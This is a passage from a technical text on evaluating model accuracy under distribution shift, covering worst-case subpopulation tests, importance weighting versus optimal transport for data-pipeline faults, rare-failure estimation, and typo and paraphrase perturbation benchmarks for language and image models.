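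Garg and colleagues prove that no method can predict a model's error rate under every kind of shift, but some methods work well on the shifts researchers have tried. Their own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled items below it equals the model's error rate on those items. It then predicts that the error rate on new inputs will equal the share of them below the same threshold. Across several image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. Its success is an observed pattern, as is the trend behind effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy predicted from its score on the standard test.

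### Evaluating the worst case

When nobody knows the target distribution, a tester can define a set of possible targets and calculate the highest loss within it. In the document example, B leads A by 4 − 10s points if a share s of the documents is long, so B is at least as accurate as A whenever at most 40% of the documents are long.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a method for more complicated cases, such as a change in how doctors work while their patients stay the same. The tester divides the variables into three sets. The immutable variables, Z, must keep their distribution, while the mutable variables, W, may change, given Z. All other variables, V, depend on these two sets in the same way as before:

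P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z)

Only P(W | Z) may change. To limit the size of the change, the tester chooses a fraction of the data, 1 − α. The method then finds the subsample of that size with the highest expected loss, selecting cases only by W and Z and keeping the distribution of Z the same as in the full data. Let h(W, Z) be the probability of selecting a case and μ(W, Z) the expected loss on such cases. The worst-case loss is

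R_α = max_h E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α

A smaller fraction allows a larger shift. With a fraction of 0.39, any combination of W and Z can become at most about 2.6 times (1/0.39) as common as in the original data.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They held patients' demographics and disease status fixed and varied the pattern of ordering a laboratory test. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and for 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. In the 39% subsample from the original hospital where the model performed worst, the ordering rate was also 23%, so the researchers expected the model to be at least as accurate at the second hospital as in that subsample. Its accuracy at the second hospital was roughly equal to the worst-case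 estimate and within that estimate's 95% interval.

This is encouraging, but it is a single check of one kind of change, between two hospitals in the same network. Accuracy is also a weak measure for this task. Only 2.1% of patients in the original data had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate.

The guarantee covers only the shifts that the tester allows. If a laboratory's new equipment changes what a test result means, P(V | W, Z) changes and the guarantee no longer applies. The method also cannot evaluate situations missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency-department records to predict performance in intensive care, where events occur that cannot occur in an emergency department. A guarantee over arbitrary groups can also be too cautious, as *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024)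 acknowledges.

Which distribution shift is worst for a model also depends on how performance is measured. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) studied models that help allocate scarce resources and found that the worst shift by one measure often differed greatly from the worst by another. A test based on the accuracy of individual predictions could therefore miss the shift that most harms the allocation.

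Another problem for an A/B comparison is that two models can have different worst cases. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared a conventional sepsis model with one trained to withstand changes in test ordering. The second model did better when they evaluated each on its own worst subsample, and the difference was statistically significant for subsamples of 10% or less. But the two subsamples can contain different patients, so this does not show which model would do better at a particular hospital. To find the largest disadvantage a candidate could have within the allowed shifts, a tester would have to search for the shift that maximizes the candidate's loss minus the other model's loss.

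### Rare cases and severe failures

Expected loss is an average, so it can hide severe faults in rare situations (corner cases), whatever distribution the tester uses. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 inputs, a model that always fails in it loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. Rostamzadeh and colleagues raise this objection and recommend that testers, like software engineers, write test cases for specific dangerous situations and rank failures by severity.

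A loss function that weights errors by severity partly addresses this objection. If the one-in-100,000 failure has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary error, it adds as much to the expected loss as ordinary errors on 1% of inputs. Someone still has to choose the weight, and the tester has to know how often the situation occurs.

Finding faults is also different from measuring reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an older study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. Finding more corner-case failures in model B than in model A therefore does not show that B is less reliable in ordinary use.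 Each failure may still be worth fixing, especially if it is dangerous.

Importance weighting lets testers run failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in service and still estimate the failure rate in service, because the results from those inputs get a smaller weight. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used this method on school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a template with changeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions. Failures were concentrated in a few of these versions. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, run with low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7.

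The method starts with random versions, then repeatedly shifts the sampling toward values that have led to failures. It also keeps drawing some versions from the original distribution, so every version can still appear and no weight becomes too large. In the best case, it reached the same precision as ordinary random sampling with 156 times fewer model runs. On one template, it estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a difference that few benchmarks are large enough to detect.

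The researchers could list every version in advance, which can't be done for an open-ended service. They also reported only combinations of model and template that produced enough failures to measure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that reweighting can miss failures that the altered sampling rarely produces, and that estimates become imprecise when a few failures carry most of the weight. The objection therefore remains strong for corner cases that nobody has thought to include.

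### Changed users or broken data

Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed but that the recorded data mean the same as before. In a deployed system, the data may instead have changed because of a fault in the software that prepares them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same change in the inputs can have either cause, and can affect a model differently depending on which it is.

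Their main example is a model that predicts which subscribers of a music service will cancel. Suppose the service sees a sharp rise in users with no listening activity. Those users may really have stopped listening, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or a join, the step that combines two data tables, may have failed and filled their activity counts with zeros.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. In the old, labelled data, 10% of users have no activity and 60% of them cancel, while 10% of active users cancel. The overall cancellation rate is 15%. In the new data, 55% have no recorded activity. If these users really stopped listening, the cancellation rate is now 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 10% = 37.5%. If a failed join replaced half of the active users' counts with zeros, the rate is still 15%.

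Importance weighting gives more weight to the inactive users in the old data, so it predicts 37.5% in both cases. Optimal transport, which Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) use in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, works the other way round. It matches old records x_s with new records x_t so as to minimise the total cost

Σ c(x_s, x_t) π(x_s, x_t)

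where c is usually the squared distance between two records and π is the weight on each match. The weights must add up to the old distribution on one side and the new distribution on the other. New records then take the labels of their old partners. This assumes that the inputs changed but the outcomes did not, so the predicted cancellation rate remains 15% in both cases.

Leest and colleagues measured the resulting errors on a public dataset from the streaming service KKBOX. They simulated changed behaviour by including more low-activity users, and simulated a failed join by setting activity to zero for a random half of users. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cancellations that were correct with the share of actual cancellations that the model predicted. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 random draws.

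| | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true, but when the assumption was false, it did worse than assuming no change. When both changes occurred, the company would have done better to keep using the old score.

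The proposed remedy is to reproduce both changes on the old data, for which the correct outcomes are known. Many data systems record whether a join succeeded. If it failed for 30% of new records, the tester makes it fail for 30% of the old ones and fills the gaps as the live system does. The tester then weights the old records to match the new population, using only variables that the fault did not affect. Finally, the tester runs the model on the altered records and compares its predictions with the known outcomes.

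The same procedure can estimate how much repairing a fault would help. The tester runs the reconstruction once with all the faults and once without that fault, and the difference between the results is the expected gain. Both runs use the new population because a fault and a population can interact, just as a model and a condition can. A failed join may do little harm among one group of users and a lot among another.

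Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public tabular datasets and on three tasks with data collected over time: cancellations, taxi journeys and loan defaults. They inserted faults such as missing values, outdated activity records and changed category codes. Reproducing both changes usually gave the most accurate estimates. With missing data in the cancellation task, its F1 estimates were off by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting, 0.112 for assuming no change and 0.157 for optimal transport. But for F1 on loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change was best, with an error of 0.029 against 0.034 for reproducing both changes.

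The results for repairs were more consistent. Accounting for the new population reduced the error in the estimated gain for every reported combination of dataset, fault type and measure. In a 12-week simulation of the music service, it also changed which repair looked most useful. In week 9, correcting the units of money amounts offered by far the largest gain, but that repair looked slightly harmful when its gain was estimated from the old population.

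In week 8 of the same simulation, the model's performance fell sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled, but the reconstruction did not reproduce the fall. The fall also occurred in the data without the inserted faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause. Users with the same recorded characteristics may have become more likely to cancel. Reweighting old records cannot reproduce such a change, and the correct outcomes arrived only after 37 days.

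The main experiments also assumed that engineers had correctly identified every inserted fault. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, estimates became less accurate as more of the faults went unidentified. The faults were simulated and the data pipelines were fairly simple, so the method's accuracy during a real incident is unknown. An error of 0.068 in F1 could hide the difference between two models. Some of the error might cancel if a tester reconstructed the same conditions for both, but the experiments measured it for one model at a time.

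### What a finite set of conditions can prove

If the grading is correct, test scores prove which model did better on the tested items. One failure disproves the claim that a model never fails. If model B beats model A under every tested condition, then by arithmetic it also beats A in every mixture of those conditions, provided that the cases within each condition stay the same. Claims about anything else need an assumption.

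| Claim | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| B beats A on other questions from the same source | The test questions are a random sample, and chance does not explain the lead |
| A beats B when 60% of documents are long | Each model's accuracy on short and on long documents stays the same |
| The sepsis model keeps a minimum accuracy when doctors order tests differently | The change stays within the chosen limits, and everything else depends on test ordering as before |
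| B beats A on scanned documents, which nobody has tested | Scanning affects the two models in a known way |

Applying a test result to an untested condition always requires an assumption, however many conditions were tested. Two models can agree on every test question and still give opposite answers to the next one. The assumption is unnecessary only if the test covers every condition in the claim, as when a full factorial test runs every combination of a fixed list of prompt instructions.

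The alternative is to collect correct outcomes from the target itself. In the screening example, confirmed diagnoses for 400 randomly chosen patients at the new hospital would give an estimate of the error rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, precise enough to tell 20% from 28%.

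## Experiments that alter the input

A company without labelled data from the setting it cares about can alter the test questions it already has, for example by adding typos. A typo usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the old answer key still works. The company also knows exactly how the two versions differ, which it would not know if it compared records from two hospitals.

The best-known early example is ImageNet-C, a 2019 image-recognition benchmark. It contains photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Many recent experiments take the same approach with text.

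### Building the experiment

The experimenter starts with questions that have known answers and chooses a rule for altering the questions. Common rules add typos, replace words with synonyms, rearrange sentences, change the layout or add irrelevant text. Each rule needs a severity, such as the share of words that get a typo, and a random seed, so that other researchers can reproduce the alterations. After checking that the known answers are still correct for the altered questions, the experimenter runs every model on both versions of every question.

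*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares two models that make decisions about messages, Laya and Jev, on clean and altered text. After fine-tuning (further training for the task), Laya led Jev on clean text by 2.3 points in Portuguese and 1.2 in English. The alterations included typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, swapped words, and missing accents and punctuation. On English text with the heaviest mixture of these, Jev led by 2.7 points. The interaction was therefore 3.9 points (1.2 + 2.7), about the same as in the four-score example.

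Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because an alteration may make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. In one experiment, *perturber* replaced words with ones that people often confuse with them, such as "their" with "there". Average accuracy barely changed, but about fifty answers changed for each model tested.

A model may also change its answer when the same question is repeated. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) ran unaltered questions twice on five small open models with random sampling turned off, and 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Changed answers are therefore evidence of fragility only if an alteration produces more of them than a repeat run does.

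### Choosing the severity

Testing a model at a single severity gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against severity. Hu and colleagues varied the share of words with a typing error from 6% to 100%. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error and then fell. When every word contained an error, the most damaging kinds of error lowered accuracy by 30 to 40 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

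The same amount of change can do very different amounts of damage. When 15.7% of the characters changed, replacing letters lowered the score by 23.8 points, but swapping neighbouring letters or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Putting three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as putting one error in each of 50%. A label such as "moderate typos" therefore means little without the rule used to generate the typos.

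A request for a mild or severe rewording also may not produce one. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, dealt with this by measuring most alterations after generating them. The measure is

s = 1 − 2M/T

where M is the number of matching characters in the original and altered texts, and T is their combined length. A text that comes out milder than requested goes into a lower level. Golsefid applied seven families of alteration, each with five levels, to 100 school mathematics problems. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 of 5,673 candidates. The rejected ones are unlikely to be a random sample, so different levels may contain different problems.

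Golsefid's "collapse point" is the lowest severity level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its score on clean problems. Across all families of alteration, the average accuracy of o4-mini, an older reasoning model, fell from 98% on clean problems to 65% at level 5. Much of this fall came from problems with an impossible premise, which appear only at level 5 and which a model should refuse to solve. The model had no collapse point for rewording, typos, formatting or two kinds of added text. A severity curve is easier to interpret when each level contains the same kind of alteration and the same problems.

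### Checking that the answer stays the same

If a typo changes 48 apples to 84, the original answer is no longer correct. A model that solves the altered problem correctly is then marked wrong and looks fragile.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered numbers as well as words. Swapping neighbouring characters in 10% of the words lowered the GSM8K score of Qwen3.5-9B from 84.5% to 56.9%. Among problems that the tested models had solved in the original version, the answer became wrong in 77% of cases in which the swap hit a number and in 33% of the others. Changing a number can change the correct answer, so some of the measured fragility is probably due to an answer key that no longer matches the problem. Hu and colleagues left all numbers intact, and swaps lowered their models' GSM8K scores by an average of only 1.9 points.

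Numbers do not explain every difference. In the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, swaps lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 27.8 points. In a later experiment on 500 problems, with the same model and the same 10% rate, they lowered it by 1.2 points. The effect varies so much within one paper that its size needs replication before anyone relies on it.

The fixed definitions in *perturber* can rule out one source of such differences, because the same text, alteration, settings and seed always produce the same output, except for 16 alterations that rely on a language model. Its developer also used a judge model to test whether each alteration preserves meaning. The judge accepted all the examples with changed formatting and padding, but only 74% of those with changed words. It accepted only 15% of the controls, which were designed to change the content. These rates are imprecise because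 the test used only six source texts.

### A large test of prompt wording

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) altered the questions in eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are GSM8K and the programming problems of HumanEval. The main results cover eight models on the multiple-choice tests.

The alterations fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and split or joined words. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement. The fourth group is paraphrases, for which GPT-4o rewrote the questions using different vocabulary, using different sentence structure, or following no fixed rule. The default settings are severe, giving each word a 50% chance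 of a typo.

The researchers define an alteration as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. For the four riskiest word-level changes, three experts checked 35 examples for each combination of benchmark and alteration. GPT-5, used as a judge, rejected five of 2,400 examples, a preservation rate of 99.8%.

That rate may be too high. The judge agreed with the experts on 94% of the examples they had both checked. Since it rejected almost nothing, most of the disagreements were probably about questions that the experts considered damaged. If 6% of the questions were unanswerable, a model with 80% accuracy that had to guess among four options on those questions would lose about 3 points for that reason alone.

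The check also left out HumanEval, where word-level changes reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied split words such as "numbe r" into their programs, which then could not run. Hu and colleagues altered only the prose descriptions in the same benchmark, and typing errors lowered their models' scores by no more than 2.5 points on average. The two experiments differ in both models and task, because the first broke names in the code that the model had to work with.

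### Separating difficulty from wording

A model's score can vary because some questions are harder than others or because it answers the same question differently when the wording changes. Let Y_ij be 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly, and 0 otherwise. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of these scores into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_i(E_j[Y_ij]) + E_i[Var_j(Y_ij)]

The first part is the variance of the questions' average scores, which measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second is the average variance within a question, which measures sensitivity to wording. Here is an invented example with four questions.

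| | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The four averages differ from 0.5 by 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5. The mean of their squares, 0.156, is the part of the variance due to difficulty. The mean of the last column, 0.094, is the part due to wording. The brittleness score is wording's share of the total variance, 0.094/0.25, or 37.5%.

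Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and for more than a quarter in the two commercial models.

These shares are easy to misread because they depend on how many questions a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 right in half of their versions. Wording then accounts for 53% of the variance in its results. If another model is always right on 50 questions, always wrong on 40 and right half the time on the last 10, the share is only 10%, even though wording affects the same number of questions. A high brittleness score can therefore result from high accuracy on the benchmark, and it cannot replace a direct comparison of how much accuracy two models lose.

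The split also counts random variation between runs as sensitivity to wording, because the researchers ran each version only once. They assume this variation is small and describe the wording share as an upper bound. But *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results still varied between runs at temperature zero, as did the answers in the repeat test by Hu and colleagues.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. A disagreement rate of 7.5% therefore means a variance of 0.0375. For a model with 80% accuracy, the total variance is 0.16, so variation between runs alone would account for about 23% of it. The 7.5% rate comes from other models and may be lower for the commercial ones, but it is high enough to cast doubt on their figure of "more than a quarter". Running each version several times, as in Wang's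 method, would separate the two effects.

### What the alterations did to the models

The table gives selected results on the six multiple-choice benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples. Each drop is the largest in its group and is given in percentage points. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
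| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Putting quotation marks around the prompt reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. This drop of 21.6 points is the largest in the paper, which reports it as about 21%. An earlier version of the paper gave a maximum of 12%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the model's accuracy with quotation marks was 10.7%, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the model often failed to state its choice in the required format. A user would still get no usable answer, but the cause may have little to do with reasoning.

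The most striking result for an A/B comparison is that putting quotation marks around the prompt reversed the ranking of two models from the same family. Qwen3-8B led the smaller Qwen3-4B by 2.8 points on clean questions but trailed it by 6.5 points when the quotation marks were added.

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure may overstate the effect, since one exchange between two closely matched models counts as a change. Spearman's correlation, which measures agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models trade places. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, so the order hardly changed, but 0.63 for line breaks around the prompt. The clean questions were run only once, so it is unknown how often the ranking would have changed by chance.

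The largest drop in a group overstates the typical drop, for the same reason that worst conditions do in general. Across the six word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5's largest drop was 6.5 points and its average was 3.2, while GPT-5's largest was 9.3 and its average was 5.5.

The worst change can also differ between models. Claude lost the most points to long runs of spaces, and GPT-5 to typos. GPT-5 lost 5.0 points more than Claude to typos but 2.0 points less to extra spaces. Claude was more robust on average to the six word-level changes, with extra spaces the one exception. The 95% intervals for the worst drops overlap widely, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

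### Does more reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results do not show how it performs when it reasons at length. They did test written reasoning on Claude Opus 4.5, where it reduced the average loss caused by three word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points, a small but statistically significant improvement.

Hu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B for 164 mathematics problems. The model's loss from neighbouring-key typos fell from 6.8 points to 1.8, as reasoning can often recover a misspelled word. But the loss grew from 27.0 points to 33.5 when another model had compressed a spoken question into a few words, removing information that reasoning cannot recover.

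In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, reasoning made typing errors more harmful. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 9.3 points to keyboard errors without reasoning and 14.7 with it. This may be partly because the errors altered numbers, and careful reasoning from a wrong number leads to a wrong answer. The comparison also used only 100 questions per benchmark. Together, the three studies do not support a general rule that reasoning makes a model robust.

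### Synonyms and sentence structure

Paraphrasing the questions did little to lower the open-weight models' scores in the study by Romanou and colleagues, and it raised some of them. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 46.7% when GPT-4o freely reworded the questions. The researchers suggest that machine paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising their language. If so, a gain from clearer wording could hide a loss from unfamiliar wording. Rewordings written by people would be a better test.

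Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found a larger effect on 23 models. They used a language model to replace words with synonyms in one version of each question and to change the sentence structure in another. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points and new sentence structures by 1.6. They concluded that models depend more on particular words than on grammar.

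But the synonyms also changed the answer options. In a question about Abraham Maslow, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". The original is the established name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knows the theory might hesitate over the new option, and a model that can answer other questions about the theory might not select it. Changing the options breaks Messing's rule that different prompt wordings must leave the benchmark's own content unchanged. The 7.7 points therefore reflect both sensitivity to wording and damage to technical terms.

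Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more points on MMLU. GPT-OSS-120b fell by 9.7 points from 86.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell by 7.0 from 58.0%. However, a model that starts near 25%, the score expected from guessing, can lose only a few points. As a share of accuracy above 25%, the larger model lost 16% and the smaller one 21%. The conclusion that larger models are less robust on this test therefore depends on measuring the loss in points.

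The ranking of the 23 models on MMLU hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, was 0.98 for synonyms, so about two or three of the 253 pairs changed order. The measure behind the 63% figure would still count this as a changed ranking, so the two studies' findings differ less than their summaries suggest. Rankings were less stable on tests of reading comprehension and clinical advice, with τ between 0.87 and 0.93.

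### When the answer should change

A model that gave the same answer to every input would pass every test described so far in which the correct answer stays the same, so a complete test also needs alterations that change the correct answer.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) used 50 programming problems from the website LeetCode. They swapped a decisive word, for example "max" for "min", and ran each model's program on the tests for the original problem. Only 54% of the programs failed these tests. The rest had solved the original problem instead of the changed one.

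The models probably responded to the change in fewer than 54% of their programs, because a program can also fail the old tests by simply being wrong. The models had failed about 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. If they still failed those, the new word changed between 39% and 46% of their programs. Those programs may not solve the new problem either, as nobody tested them on it.

The function's name explains part of the result. It often describes the original task, so a model given "min" in the text and "max" in the name may reasonably treat the text as a mistake. When the researchers replaced the name with a neutral one, the share of programs that ignored the change and passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%.

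In another condition, the researchers deleted words from the problem in ten steps. When they left the function name intact, 85% of the programs passed even after a reported 90% of the text had been deleted. (According to one description of the method, each step deleted 10% of the remaining words, which would remove only 65% in total.) The models probably recognised well-known problems from the function name and reproduced familiar solutions. An ordinary robustness score would count the result as excellent, but reproducing a familiar solution would be a fault if a customer's problem only resembled a well-known one.

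The models showed a similar weakness on Golsefid's unanswerable problems. All four flagged missing information in 92% to 95% of cases, but three of them flagged impossible premises in only 7% or 8% and usually calculated a number in the rest. Phi-4-mini, a small model that was the weakest on ordinary problems, flagged impossible premises in 47%. Accuracy on answerable questions would not have revealed this difference.

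### Cause and frequency

If two versions of a question differ only in a controlled alteration, and accuracy falls by more than it varies between repeat runs, that is strong evidence that the alteration caused the fall. The conclusion applies to the models, questions and settings tested.

Researchers need further experiments to identify which feature of an alteration lowered a model's scores. Hu and colleagues found that rewriting questions as casual speech lowered scores by 4.6 points. Adding fillers such as "um" to the written questions lowered them by 2.6 points, which suggested that fillers caused much of the loss. But removing the fillers from the spoken version did not raise scores, so something else about its structure must also be harmful. Zhu and colleagues found that errors lowered scores by 21.0 points when placed in the relevant part of a mathematics problem, but by only 2.5 points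 when placed in an irrelevant sentence of equal length.

Experiments that alter the input do not show how often the alteration occurs in real use. Hu et al., Zhu et al. and Romanou et al. all generated typing errors by program and did not measure how often users make them. Inputs with real errors may also differ in other ways, because people who type on phones or in a second language may ask different questions. A model's success on artificial changes is therefore only weak evidence that it will handle natural ones.

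The choice between the two Qwen models depends on how often each alteration occurs. If their scores are weighted by frequency, as in the four-score example, Qwen3-8B has the higher average as long as rows of quotation marks surround fewer than 30% of prompts. Few services are likely to receive that many such prompts, so a company could reasonably choose the larger model despite its severe failure on them. The decision could be closer for typos or missing words, which the company would need to count in its own traffic.

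## Experiments on naturally different data and on retrained models

Typos and added punctuation are easy to generate, but data also change for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera or a new group of patients. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. The classifiers are now old, but the paper's two measures of robustness remain useful.

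All the models sorted photographs into the categories of ImageNet, which was then the standard benchmark for image recognition. Seven of the conditions were natural shifts, which used unmodified images. One, ImageNetV2, consists of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure used to create the original test. People do about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied settings.

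### Effective and relative robustness

Models with higher accuracy on standard test data usually also have higher accuracy on shifted data, so a gain on shifted data does not by itself show that a technique made a model more robust. Many earlier papers had claimed improved robustness based on such gains.

Taori and colleagues separated robustness from standard accuracy with the help of 78 standard models, trained without any special technique for robustness. They fitted a curve to these models' scores. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the curve predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

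ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(standard accuracy of f)

Relative robustness compares a model before and after an intervention, such as a new training method. If f′ is the model after the intervention, then

τ(f′) = shifted accuracy of f′ − shifted accuracy of f

Here is an invented example with one original model and three attempts to improve it.

| | Standard test | Shifted test | Predicted shifted score | ρ | τ |
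|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 65% | 65% | 0 | – |
| Larger model | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0 | +5 |
| Trained on distorted images | 60% | 53% | 47% | +6 | −12 |
| Trained on more varied images | 80% | 73% | 70% | +3 | +8 |

The larger model scores 5 points higher than the original on the shifted test, but so does any standard model that reaches 80% on the standard test. The model trained on distorted images scores 53% on the shifted test, which is unusually high for a model with 60% standard accuracy but 12 points below the original model's score. Only training on more varied images improves both the score on the shifted test and how that score compares with those of models with similar standard accuracy.

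If the original model lies on the curve, the two measures are related by

τ(f′) = ρ(f′) + [β(standard accuracy of f′) − β(standard accuracy of f)]

For the distorted images, this gives 6 + (47 − 65) = −12. The intervention adds 6 points of robustness but loses 18 through lower accuracy in general.

A similar loss occurred on a test made from real videos. The standard score was accuracy on one frame of each video, and the shifted score was accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models, which learn from images with tiny changes chosen to fool them, averaged ρ = +6.7 points but τ = −8.5 points, so ordinary models would have been better for classifying video frames. By the same formula, the adversarially trained models' lower general accuracy reduced their shifted score by about 15 points, an approximation because the average for τ covers only one family of models.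 On a second video test, the averages were ρ = +4.9 points and τ = −0.7 points.

Measuring effective robustness requires scores from many reference models, since two models are not enough to fit a curve. The result also depends on which reference models the researchers choose. A company that compares only A and B can measure the interaction between model and condition, but it cannot tell whether either model's drop in accuracy is unusual given its accuracy on the original test data.

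### Artificial and natural shifts

Robustness to artificial changes only weakly predicted robustness to the new ImageNetV2 photographs. Taori and colleagues calculated each non-standard model's effective robustness on both kinds of test. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 means that one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

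Robustness to some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than average robustness across all corruptions did. For example, models that were more robust to changes in brightness tended to do better on the new datasets. But models trained on images with altered brightness were not substantially more robust on those datasets.

There were exceptions on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. A model trained on heavily distorted images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points, and its relative robustness was also positive, at 5.7. Training that makes a model less dependent on fine texture could help with paintings but may help little on ImageNetV2, whose photographs look like ordinary ImageNet photographs. Whether an artificial test is informative therefore depends on the natural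 shift it is meant to represent.

### More varied training data

Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main intervention that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains on new datasets were small. On ImageNetV2, the best such model lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the usual 8.6, after training on 300 million extra images. Another model trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so a large dataset did not guarantee any gain.

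Taori and colleagues also trained models on parts of ImageNet, with fewer images per category or fewer categories. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the same curve, so the number of images alone did not explain the gains, at least at this scale. Diversity is a plausible explanation, but the large models also differed in design and training, and no experiment varied diversity while holding everything else fixed.

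Much larger gains came from vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, called a model robust if its standard accuracy was at least 75% and it kept at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted data. The three models that met this standard on natural shifts were all vision-language models trained on at least 400 million images. One of them, OpenAI's CLIP, kept 93.8% of its accuracy on natural shifts but only 67.6% on artificial ones.

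No model passed on artificial shifts, but the other two vision-language models had no published results on them. Measuring the share of accuracy kept also favours models with lower standard accuracy. The image classifier EfficientNet-L2 kept 80.7% of its accuracy on natural shifts, but its standard accuracy was 88.3%, against 75.5% for CLIP. Multiplying each model's standard accuracy by the share it kept gives an accuracy of about 71% on the shifted data for both.

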